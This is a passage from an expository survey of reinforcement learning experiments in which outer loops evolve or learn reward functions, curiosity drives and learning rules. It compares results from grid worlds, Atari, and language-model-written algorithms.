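In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues looked for behavior closer to play. They put two boxes in randomly chosen corners of a similar grid. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one condition, every closed box held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so anything the agent did in that half could raise its fitness only later.

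The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned values to combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. In both conditions, the best one favoured the moment at which a box opens. When food was available from the start, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 at that moment and between −0.05 and −0.01 otherwise. When food came late, it received −0.01 at that moment and −0.05 otherwise. Both rewards were negative in the late-food condition, but the agent still learned to open boxes because learning depends on the difference between rewards. It spent the half of its life before food arrived opening boxes and learning the way between them, which prepared it to get the food later.

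The agent with the best reward also learned a better routine. It ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while the agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

That comparison was fairly hard to win, because the best fitness-based reward also produced some exploration. It gave a small negative reward whenever the agent was hungry, which was nearly all the time. The agent's initial estimates were close to zero, so everything it tried turned out slightly worse than expected, and whatever it had not tried looked better by comparison. A reward function can thus make an agent explore without including a term for novelty.

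Singh and colleagues describe the box-opening reward as a reward for play and manipulation, but it's hard to see as a general drive. It refers only to boxes, and the agent has to open a box before every meal in every world it could be born into. It is more like the reward for water than like curiosity. The late-food condition does add evidence that selection can build in a reward whose benefit comes half a lifetime later.

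Their second experiment comes closer to curiosity. A bird again hunts worms in three dead-end corridors, as in Sorg and colleagues' experiment, but this one cannot see a worm until it is standing on the same square. It lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 by 3 grid. The reward function has two parts:

r = β_F × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. An action repeated immediately earns nothing from the second part, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9 times β_c. Unlike a bonus that falls with the total number of visits, this one rises again while the bird goes without repeating the action in that situation.

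| Reward function | Weight on eating (β_F) | Weight on actions not taken recently (β_c) | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The fitness-rewarded bird did so badly because it plans with a model of what each action leads to, and that model treats the bird's current observation as all there is to know. Until the first worm, nothing in the model leads to reward, so the bird chooses actions at random. After it eats, the next worm appears in a different corridor, but the model records only that stepping to the end of the first corridor has led to a worm. Each fruitless visit lowers the estimated chance of finding food there, to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but never to zero. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. The model also assumes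 that an untried action leaves everything as it was, so it predicts no gain from exploring the rest of the grid. The bird therefore keeps going back to a spot that will stay empty until it eats somewhere else.

The best reward function did 376 times as well as the fitness reward, mostly because the planner broke down when given the fitness reward. Random behaviour is a fairer comparison, because a bird that moves at random also explores for its whole life, but unsystematically. The best reward function did nearly seven times as well as random behaviour, and that difference comes from exploring systematically.

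Even the best bird lacked a memory, and the novelty reward only partly compensated for this. A bird that remembered which corridor ends it had checked since its last meal, and went to the nearest unchecked one, would need about 8.7 steps per worm and could eat roughly 1,150 worms in a lifetime. The novelty reward achieved about a third of that. The reward would probably lose most of its value if the outer loop could give the bird a memory instead.

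### Choosing when each drive matters

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolution to set how strongly three drives should count at each stage of training. The task reward stayed at full strength throughout:

r = r_task + 0.003 × [ α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × proximity ]

Agency gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's position, direction or load changes. Novelty is the 1/√N bonus for rarely visited states. Proximity, which Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba calls reactivity, gives more reward the closer the agent is to the goal, so it is not a general drive. Each drive's weight follows a line through five points spread over training, so the outer loop sets 15 numbers. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba took the three drives from human development, where agency is supposed to come first, in newborns, followed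 by novelty in infants and sensitivity to reward in adolescents.

The search was small. Each of four evolutionary algorithms ran for 15 generations with a population of 12, and scored each schedule using a single agent trained from one random seed. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten new agents with each winning schedule and scored them on the task alone. In the first task, DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In the second, KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

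| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Human order | 0 | 0 |
| Human order reversed | 0 | 0.628 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |

In all eight searches, novelty had the largest weight early in training. That fits the idea that a new learner benefits most from exploring, but the evidence is weak. The best schedule beat the task reward by 0.076 on DoorKey, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, and by 0.031 on KeyCorridor, less than one standard error. Three of the four evolved schedules did worse than the task reward on KeyCorridor. With two of them, seven of the ten agents scored zero.

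On KeyCorridor, no search improved on the best schedule in its starting population, so evolution there only selected the best of twelve initial guesses. CMA-ES and xNES arrived at the same relative weights as each other, as did DE and L-SHADE, so the four searches produced only two distinct schedules. The DoorKey result is stronger evidence because the searches there improved over several generations before levelling off.

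Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba concludes from the zeros at the bottom of the table that timing matters and that merely having several drives does not help. Badly sized weights could also explain the zeros. Agency and proximity give reward on every step until the episode ends, and reaching the goal ends it, so an agent with badly sized weights could collect more reward by wandering near the goal than by reaching it. The search could shrink a harmful weight almost to nothing, whereas the hand-made schedules could not adjust. If so, the evolved schedules may have done better partly because the search reduced the drives' weights. Consistent with this, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports that the two algorithms that did better on KeyCorridor gave the three drives smaller weights.

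### Testing selected drives on a new task

A general drive should also help on tasks that were not used to select it. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* and published the protocol before running the search.

Each candidate reward had four needs, each relieved by a different kind of event: seeing a view that was new in that episode, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a level h, from 0 to 1, and a weight w. The total discomfort V was the sum of w × h² over the four needs, and the reward at each step was the fall in V. For each need, the search set the weight, how much one event lowered the level, and how fast the level rose again. Weights could be negative, so the search could select a dislike of new views.

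Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each, one with an evolutionary algorithm and one that drew candidates at random. In both searches, Metoyer evaluated candidates on two tasks, DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup. Metoyer then trained 20 agents with each winner on those tasks and on a third, KeyCorridorS3R2, which neither search had used. The scores are average success rates over all of training.

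| Reward | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task plus novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Winner of random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Winner of evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The selected drives transferred to the new task, where the evolved reward clearly beat the task reward, the novelty bonus and the random-search winner, although only 4 of its 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably. The novelty bonus alone helped much less on every task, so rewards for handling objects must account for much of the gain.

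The hand-designed reward did best on the new task because Metoyer had limited its events to the two that mattered there, picking up a key and opening the door that starts out locked. All 20 of its agents solved the task. On UnlockPickup, where it used general events like the others, it did far worse than the evolved reward. This is the trade-off between specific and general rewards that the theory predicts. However, the evidence comes from only one new task, and the hand-designed reward also differed in that its need for doors grew back.

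The evolved reward function rewarded the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box of each episode, but no later ones. Only the need for new views grew back, over about 258 steps. In the best reward function found by random search, the need for new views also grew back, but the needs for pickups and doors did not. This is weak evidence that selection favors a lasting reward for novelty and a quickly satisfied one for handling things, since it comes from two reward functions on tasks that each require only a short series of pickups and door openings.

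Random search did about as well as evolution on the two training tasks, which suggests that the search had little to find. Metoyer suggests that success depended mainly on four yes-or-no choices: a positive weight on pickups, a positive weight on doors, and no regrowth for either. About one random candidate in 16 would get all four right, or seven or eight in 120.

In a final test, Metoyer added a button that set every need to zero without penalty. Pressing it at the start of an episode gave 0.64, the most that the evolved reward could give in a whole episode. New agents trained with the button on DoorKey-8x8 averaged 0.136, compared with 0.829 without it, and did worse than agents with no drives at all. Late in training they pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random would, so they were not exactly addicted to it. More likely, the drives no longer guided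 them towards keys and doors. The search had never included such a button, so it could not select against rewards that the button would spoil.

### Rewards tied to events in a game

The best-known success of an evolved reward function involved no general drives. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained DeepMind agents to play Capture the Flag in *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to take each other's flags on a map that changes every game. The result comes only after five minutes and thousands of actions, so it is a poor signal to learn from.

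The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each agent had its own rule for converting those points into reward, and learned to increase that reward. The outer loop judged a population of 30 agents by whether their teams won, and replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. It adjusted the reward rules as well as settings such as the learning rate. Agents that trained on the game result alone learned nothing. Agents with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below the evolved agents, which won more often than strong human players.

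These agents coped with maps they had never seen. Once an agent had found the entrances to the two bases, most of what it recalled from memory came from those places. Agents also learned to follow a teammate who was carrying a flag and to wait in the opponents' base for a flag to reappear. Their rewards came from game points, though someone watching might think they were interested in unfamiliar places or liked company. An outer loop can therefore produce strong, adaptable players by setting the value of a few particular events, at least when a game designer has already marked the events that matter. The experiment did not test whether a novelty reward would also have been selected, since the reward rule took only game points as its input.

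### Who chose the candidates

In all of these experiments, people decided which drives the search could choose from. Singh and colleagues say they included a term in the bird's reward function for actions not taken recently because they expected systematic exploration to help. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba wrote the novelty formula and fixed its overall scale. Metoyer listed the four events. In each case, the search only set the weight of a novelty reward that people had already supplied.

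The results are still informative despite this objection. The bird's weight on novelty could have been zero or negative, but it was almost seven times the weight on eating. Negative weights do occur in such searches, as when Metoyer's random search selected a small negative weight on dropping things. The experiments therefore do test whether a novelty reward, once available, helps a limited learner to score well. They are much weaker tests of whether outer loops tend to arrive at general drives, because that depends on which rewards the experimenters chose to list.

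The menus also lacked any reward for empowerment, for a growing stock of resources or for rank. Agency is loosely related to empowerment, but it rewards causing any change, however few options the agent has. A need for pickups somewhat resembles wanting possessions, but both of Metoyer's winners satisfied it permanently after one or two. Other menus leave out novelty. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population whose members inherit their reward functions with mutations, and as the title indicates, the rewards concerned food and movement. A search like that could not have found curiosity, however useful it might have been.

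One response is to search over programs instead of weights. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) returned to the world of hunger and thirst and used genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs by recombining and altering the better ones. The programming language could express any computable function. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best of the 3,240. Adding the animal's position as an input produced a slightly better reward, though progress was slower for about the first ten generations. Niekum then added two or four random numbers as inputs, and progress slowed only a little, so the search seems to have found programs that ignore them.

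In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) argued that searching over reward functions should be most useful when environments differ between lifetimes, when they change within a lifetime, and when lifetimes are short. William Langdon, who catalogued the paper, judged the gains slight in an unchanging world and larger when the world changes or lifetimes are short. Exploration is useful under much the same conditions.

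Yet the method could hardly have found curiosity, however expressive its language for reward functions, because the inputs described only the present moment (hunger, thirst and position). A reward function with these inputs cannot distinguish a square the animal has visited a hundred times from one it has never seen.

### Rewards learned from raw experience

The best answer to the menu objection is an experiment that gave the reward function the agent's history but no formula for using it. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) made the reward function a recurrent neural network. Its input was the agent's history since the start of its life: states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes. Its output was the reward for the current step. The researchers did not build in a count of visits or a measure of surprise.

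The agent started each life untrained and learned only from this number, not from the task reward. The outer loop used gradients to adjust the reward network so that the agent would collect more task reward over its whole life. Tracing the effect of each adjustment through thousands of the agent's updates took too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues stopped after a limited number and trained a second network to estimate the task reward still to come.

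In the first world, one square in a set of rooms was the goal, and the agent couldn't see which. The goal stayed in place for a life of 200 episodes and moved between lives. The learned reward led the agent to squares it had not yet visited until it found the goal, then rewarded it for going straight there. Two standard curiosity bonuses, one based on visit counts and one on prediction error, also made agents explore, but kept drawing them away from the goal after they had found it. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the task reward or the count-based bonus.

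Another world had three objects. In each life, object A was worth a fixed amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A is worth nothing on average, so a short-sighted agent would settle for C and collect about 0.25 per visit. An agent that tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one can expect about 0.40. The learned reward produced this behaviour by encouraging a visit to both A and C, in either order, and then return visits to whichever was worth more. It discouraged visits to B throughout, even though the agent did not know B's exact value, because B had never been worth having in any earlier life.

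A third world added a key, which the agent had to fetch before it could open any of three boxes. Agents that learned from the task reward never opened a box. Those that used the learned reward came close to the best possible performance, even though the positions of all the objects changed every episode and the world had more than three billion possible states.

In one world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object the agent was exploiting. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly to the swap. It had a built-in tendency to avoid settling on one object at certain times of life, which has no name among the standard drives.

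Zheng and colleagues also varied the design. A reward network given only the current step performed poorly in every world. An outer loop that counted only the current episode's task reward did worse in three of the four worlds, because it counted an unlucky visit to A only as a loss. Both results support the theory that selection favours exploration when the score covers the agent's whole lifetime and the reward function can detect what is new.

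An outer loop can arrive at something like curiosity without being given it as an option. It is less certain how general that curiosity is, because the reported tests changed the agent's actions and learning algorithm but not the floor plan. A network that always trains on the same rooms could learn an efficient route through them, and the resulting behavior would look the same as if it were rewarding visits to new squares. Testing the network in rooms of a different shape would distinguish the two.

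The reward also differs from the usual idea of a drive because it switches off. Zheng and colleagues' network rewards exploring only while there is a goal to find or, in the three-object world, a value to learn. That is closer to information gain than to a permanent reward for novelty, and closest to an estimate of when exploring is still worthwhile. Although the outer loop had this much freedom, it did not produce curiosity that persists after exploring stops being useful.

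The search might not have used a reward at all if it had not been restricted to reward functions. Zheng and colleagues compared their agents with RL², which uses recurrent networks with memory like those Clune describes. RL² did better as long as the agent's actions stayed the same. An RL² agent begins each life already able to move about and search, whereas an agent with a learned reward must first learn how to move.

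The ranking of the two methods reversed when Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down. RL² did poorly, while the learned reward still worked. The reward also helped agents that had four extra diagonal moves and agents with a different learning algorithm, neither of which could use the RL² network. A reward specifies what to reach and leaves the agent to learn how. An outer loop should therefore encode what it finds in rewards when the next generation may have a different body or way of learning, and in behaviour when both will stay the same. Animal bodies change over evolutionary time, but in much AI training the actions stay fixed, which weakens the case for expecting evolved drives there.

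### Candidates written by language models

More recent work uses a language model to write the candidates. In *R²E* (2026), a language model generates the space of possible reward functions for a task such as a physics simulation, an outer loop searches it, and a pool stores the best five. This greatly expands the set of candidates, but the set is still not neutral, because language models are trained on a lot of text about curiosity. If one suggested a novelty bonus, it would be hard to tell whether the search had discovered the idea or the model had reproduced it from its training text.

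An outer loop of this kind may also stay close to the task reward. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), the learners were language models, and on mathematics problems with checkable answers the search came to rely mainly on the reward for a correct result. The theory would predict this when the fitness score is already a good signal to learn from.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, allow the widest range of reward functions among these experiments. One language model takes in a population of reward programs and proposes changes, and another writes the new programs, which can keep a record of earlier steps in the episode. The researchers train a separate agent on each program, then score every agent on every program's reward. A program survives if its own agent scores higher on it than every other agent in the population, and higher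 than random play.

The method produced varied behaviour in a card-handling world and three simulated-body tasks. By the method's own measure, the behaviour was 1.8 times as varied as when a language model altered the surviving programs without an overall plan. The evolved agents' behaviours were also useful later, on ten card tasks that Bolouri and colleagues had fixed in advance. A controller that chose among these behaviours usually did better after 10,000 episodes than an agent trained on the task from scratch for 20,000.

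That rule for survival, however, does not test whether a reward helps an agent do well at anything other than earning that reward. A program that rewarded entering new states would survive if its agent was the best at entering new states, and a program that rewarded holding a particular card would survive if its agent was the best at holding that card. The candidate rewards are about as open-ended as any so far, but without a separate measure of performance, the survival of a curiosity reward in this system would not be evidence that selection for performance favours curiosity.

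## Experiments that search over programs and learning rules

To reward novelty, an agent must be able to detect it, and in most of the searches so far a person had written the method for doing so in advance. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used the outer loop to search for that method. They suspected that evolution produced curiosity because exploring early in life exposes an animal to experiences that help it later, so they searched for short programs that would lead an artificial learner to such experiences.

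### A program between the world and the learner

Normally the environment sends the learner an observation and a reward after each action. Alet and colleagues put a "curiosity module" between the two, which takes the observations, actions and task rewards as input and sends the learner a substitute reward. The learner, a standard algorithm called PPO with fixed settings, never receives the task reward and learns only to increase the substitute. The outer loop searches for the module that leads to the most task reward over the learner's whole lifetime.

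The module consists of two programs. The first calculates a curiosity reward, i, from each action and the observations before and after it. The second combines i with the task reward, r, and the agent's age.

Each curiosity program is a small graph of operations. Some operations store data, such as recent observations or the weights of a neural network. Others calculate values, such as the distance between two vectors, or adjust the weights to reduce an error. For example, the language can express random network distillation, a known method in which one network keeps its random starting weights and a second learns to copy its output. The reward is the gap between the two outputs, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with practice. The adjustable weights therefore give the program a memory of what the agent has seen without storing a list.

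The same program can run in very different worlds, using an image-processing network where the agent sees pictures and a simpler network where it receives, say, joint angles. A program that has to work with both kinds of input cannot refer to a key, a door or a food patch, so every reward in this language was general. The search could therefore compare general drives with one another, but not with specific ones.

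### Searching 52,000 programs

Alet and colleagues limited each program to seven operations and discarded the obviously useless ones without training any agents. They found duplicates by giving two programs the same random seed and made-up data and comparing the outputs. They also dropped any program whose networks could minimise their error without using the observations, because such a program learns nothing about the world. About 52,000 programs remained.

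Testing a program means training agents from scratch, so the first search used an environment that took little compute to run. The agent saw an image of a room laid out as a grid and could step forward, turn left, or turn right. Its lifetime was 2,500 steps.

Two further measures saved time. Each of four machines kept its best 625 programs as a benchmark and stopped any new program whose learning curve fell clearly below theirs. The machines also predicted how well an untried program would do from the results of the ten most similar programs, meaning those that used the same operations about equally often. The predictions correlated only moderately with the real scores (0.54), but they were still useful for deciding what to try first. The search took the program with the best prediction nine times out of ten, and otherwise took one at random.

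In this way the researchers tried only 26,000 programs, half of the total, and estimated that these would include 88% of the best 1%. The search took 32 GPUs ten hours, or 13 GPU-days. Only about 0.5% of the programs, roughly 130 of those tried, did significantly better than the rest.

### The winning program

The best program used five operations. Alet and colleagues call it FAST, for Fast Action-Space Transition. It trains a single network, f, to look at an observation and guess which action the agent has just taken to get there. It then applies f to the observations before and after each step and pays the agent for the difference:

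i = ‖ f(s′) − f(s) ‖

Suppose the network has learned that a view of the corner usually follows a left turn and a view of open floor usually follows a step forward. Moving from the first view to the second then gives a large reward. Walking into a wall gives none, because the view stays the same and so does the network's guess about the action. The network gradually learns to imitate the agent's habits, so FAST in effect rewards the agent for moving quickly between situations in which it behaves differently.

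FAST doesn't quite reward novelty, because nothing in its formula makes the reward shrink as a place becomes familiar, as it does in random network distillation. In theory, FAST should also handle the noisy television. Every new picture follows the same button press, so a well-trained network would make the same prediction each time and the reward would be close to zero.

Of the top 16 programs, 13 were variants of FAST. The other three were variants of a more complicated program. Its reward depends partly on prediction errors, which are larger in unvisited places, and partly on how different the new observation is from the last. So even when the outer loop selected directly for exploration, most of the best programs rewarded a certain kind of change, and exploration followed from that. As far as Alet and colleagues know, nobody had proposed either program before. They guess that FAST looked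 too simple to work and that the other was too complicated for a person to design.

### Curiosity that fades with age

The second part of the module decides how much curiosity should count. Alet and colleagues searched for it separately, on a simulated moon landing called lunar lander, using the best curiosity program from an earlier and smaller search. They compared 2,500 formulas of up to five operations. The best was

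r̂ = [ (1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r ] / (1 + i)

Here t is the agent's age in steps, T is the length of its life, and r̂ is the reward that the learner receives. For example, if the curiosity reward is 0.1 and the task reward is 1, the formula gives:

| Point in life | Contribution of curiosity | Contribution of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.055 | 0.455 |
| End | 0.009 | 0.909 |

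An agent gets no reward from the task at birth and almost none from curiosity in old age. This agrees with the theory, in which exploring is most useful early in life. The search could have produced a formula with fixed weights or one without curiosity, since the available operations allowed both.

However, the formula's encouragement to explore fades on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent has found anything, and the formula requires T, the length of the agent's life, in advance. The reward that Zheng and colleagues' network learned instead stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal. The formula also comes from one search, in one environment, with one curiosity program, so a different task might have favoured a different schedule.

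### Results in other worlds

With the formula fixed, Alet and colleagues tried the 2,000 best programs from the grid on lunar lander and on acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Lives lasted 37,500 and 50,000 steps, and the agent received a few numbers instead of an image. Over 90% of the programs that had done significantly well in the grid also did well in each of these worlds. The selected programs beat three published curiosity methods on acrobot and were about equal to them on lunar lander.

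The hardest tests were ant and hopper, two simulated robots that had to learn to move within a lifetime of 500,000 steps. Alet and colleagues ran the 16 best programs from the grid, the three published methods, and four baselines whose "curiosity" was a constant (0, 1 or −1) or random noise. The intervals below are the estimated mean reward per episode, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
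|---|---|---|
| Constant or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Selected programs | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The selected programs clearly beat the baselines and did about as well as the published methods. The published methods' interval has a higher midpoint in both worlds, but that estimate is based on only six runs, two per method.

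The mixing formula may explain part of the advantage over the baselines. When i is zero, the formula reduces to (t/T) × r, so the agent with no curiosity received no reward at the start of its lifetime and its full task reward only at the end. An agent that received the full task reward from the beginning would have been a fairer comparison.

### What the first search selected for

The main limit of the experiment is that fitness in the grid was the number of different cells the agent visited during its life. This selected directly for exploration, so the winners' exploration is unsurprising. Their success doesn't show that selection for something else, such as food, would lead to curiosity.

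Only the later tests bear on that question. They show that programs the outer loop selected for covering ground also help agents land a spacecraft or move a robot. This supports the theory's premise that a general drive can serve many ends, but the outer loop did not select the programs for their usefulness on these tasks. The search for the mixing formula comes closer to a test of the theory because it scored formulas by performance on a task, and the selected formula still included curiosity, at least for young agents.

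The language also biased the search toward certain algorithms. Alet and colleagues built it from parts of known curiosity methods, including untrained networks, groups of networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, and memories that look up the nearest past observation. They left out visit counts (the simplest novelty bonus), learning progress (the standard remedy for noisy televisions), methods that set the agent its own goals, and methods that reward it for acquiring varied skills. FAST is therefore the best of one family, and the search could not compare it with the methods left out.

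### A learning rule with no separate curiosity reward

An outer loop that can change the whole learning rule may not need a curiosity reward. The largest search of this kind produced DiscoRL, a learning rule that matched or beat human-designed ones on Atari. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) searched over the weights of a neural network that determines how other agents learn, according to *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* article.

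In most reinforcement learning, a person decides what the agent should predict, such as the reward it can expect from its current state. A DiscoRL agent also outputs 600 numbers that have no meaning at the start. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), the learning rule takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, including these numbers, and sets targets for both the predictions and the action probabilities. The agent then adjusts its weights to move towards those targets. The rule is random at first, so agents learn nothing from it. An outer loop improves the rule by running many agents in different games, measuring the reward they go on to collect, and following the gradient back through their updates.

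Oh and colleagues trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, on those games plus two further collections. They then used the rules, unchanged, to train new agents in games outside the search, including *NetHack* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. The rules performed well there too, and did better when the search included more games and more varied ones. The search for Disco103 ran for 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores.

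Oh and colleagues also examined what the 600 numbers had come to represent. They found that the predictions captured events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices would be. Information about that randomness might help a rule decide when to explore, but it concerns the agent's behaviour, not how unfamiliar the world is. Nothing they describe resembles a novelty bonus. The rule also cannot count visits directly, because it reads the agent's predictions instead of its observations. It could track familiarity only if the predictions came to carry that information.

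Disco103 also has a memory that lasts for the agent's whole life. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that this memory helps the rule adjust to small rewards. On a simple ball-catching game, the rule worked well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the rule worked well only with multipliers of one and above. This doesn't rule out other uses for the memory, such as recording what is new.

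Luo also tested exploration directly with DeepSea, a standard puzzle in which the agent reaches the goal only if it makes the right move in every row. Each extra row halves the chance of success by random play. Luo gave every learner 12,000 attempts and recorded how many runs found the reward at least once. A2C and DQN are standard human-designed algorithms.

| Rows | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random play |
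|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

Disco103 found the reward less often than random play at every depth, by a margin too large to be chance. A learner can do worse than random play if it starts repeating the same actions before it has found the reward. A reward for novelty should prevent that by drawing the agent towards squares it has rarely reached. In this puzzle at least, the rule doesn't behave as if it contained such a reward.

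An important limitation of the test is that Luo's agents lived for fewer than 200,000 steps, while those in the original search lived for between 20 million and 200 million. The rule might explore better over a longer life. When Gaspard used Disco103 to train small agents on the Atari game *Q\*bert*, they kept improving for much longer, with the average score rising from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after four million. Even at four million steps, though, DQN beat Disco103 on four of Gaspard's six tasks, so the rule's benchmark results do not carry over to every kind of agent.

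An outer loop might also have selected only weakly for exploration if its games often rewarded agents without it. Gaspard's own experiment fits this idea. It trained a DiscoRL-style rule from scratch on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. These games gave a reward at every step and always ended after 128 steps. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with an untrained rule on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people. But on acrobot, where an agent loses a point on every step until it reaches the goal, the rule's agents almost never succeeded within 500,000 steps, by which point DQN was near its final score. Four of the rule's five agents did learn to reach the goal by four million steps. Gaspard thinks games with such frequent rewards may give the rule little training on long-range problems, but notes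 that more training might also have closed the gap.

### Programs written by language models

In 2025 and 2026, several groups had language models write the candidate programs, which removes the need for a special language like Alet and colleagues'. When the programs are reward functions, the first candidates are usually specific to the task. According to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), earlier systems such as Eureka gave the model a description of the task and asked for reward code. That paper searches over the agent's observations as well as its rewards. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation. Its language model creates the first population by varying a template that has a large bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a term for the distance to the goal. Because these task-specific terms are already useful, a general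 bonus would have to improve on them to survive. The search on mathematics problems described earlier suggests that this is difficult when the task already gives a good signal.

General terms are more common when the language model writes the whole learning algorithm. In *DiscoGen* (2026), an automated system improved the instructions given to a model that writes reinforcement learning algorithms. One resulting set of instructions recommended "moderate exploration", with a weight of 0.015 to 0.025 on entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices. An entropy reward is general, but it differs from curiosity because it encourages varied actions whether or not they lead to anything new. The same instructions described a larger network as the more reliable improvement.

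*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) gives more evidence about which terms survive. The study evolved complete learning algorithms for ten generations and judged each by its average score on five standard control tasks. The two best algorithms came from separate runs with the same language model, GPT-5.2. Both learn to predict the consequences of actions and train the agent on short imagined futures.

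One of the two includes a term for "controllability":

C = (1/H) Σ γᵏ cₖ ‖ ∂oₖ / ∂aₖ ‖

Here H is the number of imagined steps, oₖ is a score for how desirable the agent expects step k to be, aₖ is its action, and cₖ is its confidence in the prediction. As before, γ reduces the weight of later steps. The derivative measures how much a small change in the action would change the score, so the term favours situations in which the agent's actions have more effect on the score. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the term as a learning signal for times when rewards are rare or all alike.

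Controllability resembles empowerment but counts only the agent's influence over its expected score. A lever that changes only the colour of a room adds to empowerment, because the agent can see the result, but would normally add nothing to controllability. An agent with a controllability term therefore has less reason to gather options unrelated to its task.

It is also unclear how much the term helps. After tuning, the algorithm without it scored higher on six of ten tasks, lower on two and the same on two. The search included two tasks with rare rewards, where controllability should be most useful. The algorithm with the term did better on acrobot, but the two algorithms did about equally well at driving an underpowered car up a hill. These comparisons can't isolate the term's effect because the algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers' ablations did not test the term.

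The same algorithm has another general term that works against curiosity by lowering the score of any imagined step whose outcome the algorithm cannot predict with confidence. This discourages the agent from exploiting errors in its own model. Similarly, the simulated bird did best with a built-in dislike of places where its predictions failed.

Both winning algorithms also favour futures in which the episode continues. One adds a bonus for each imagined step on which it predicts the episode will continue, and the other subtracts a penalty when it predicts the episode will end. This term is also general, since it applies to any task. It suits a task such as balancing a pole, where the episode ends when the pole falls, but it works against the goal on acrobot and the hill-climbing task, where the episode ends when the agent succeeds. The algorithms still learned both tasks, so the term evidently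 did not outweigh the task reward.

Neither winner has a novelty bonus, even though the scoring counted only an agent's best performance during training, so an agent was not penalized for doing badly while it explored. But Sygkounas and colleagues instructed the language model not to redesign exploration when altering an algorithm, beyond adjusting a single number for its strength, so the absence may reflect those instructions more than selection. The general terms that did appear may likewise reflect the model's training, since the researchers acknowledge that the algorithms recombine mechanisms people had already invented.

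## Experiments in which exploration appears without a curiosity reward

An outer loop can also train an agent's memory and behaviour directly, rather than through a reward function or a learning rule. In several experiments, agents trained this way learned to explore even though they were rewarded only for the task. If that is the usual outcome, selecting for performance may often produce agents that explore well without having a drive to explore.

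### Learning to explore from memory

The method, memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, dates from 2016, when Yan Duan, Jane Wang and their respective colleagues published versions of it. Duan's group named theirs RL² because one reinforcement learning algorithm produces another, as *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) explains. The agent is a recurrent network of the kind Clune describes, which learns within a lifetime only by changing its internal activity. At each step it receives its last action and the reward that followed, updates that activity and chooses its next action. The outer loop trains the network over many lifetimes, each with a new task.

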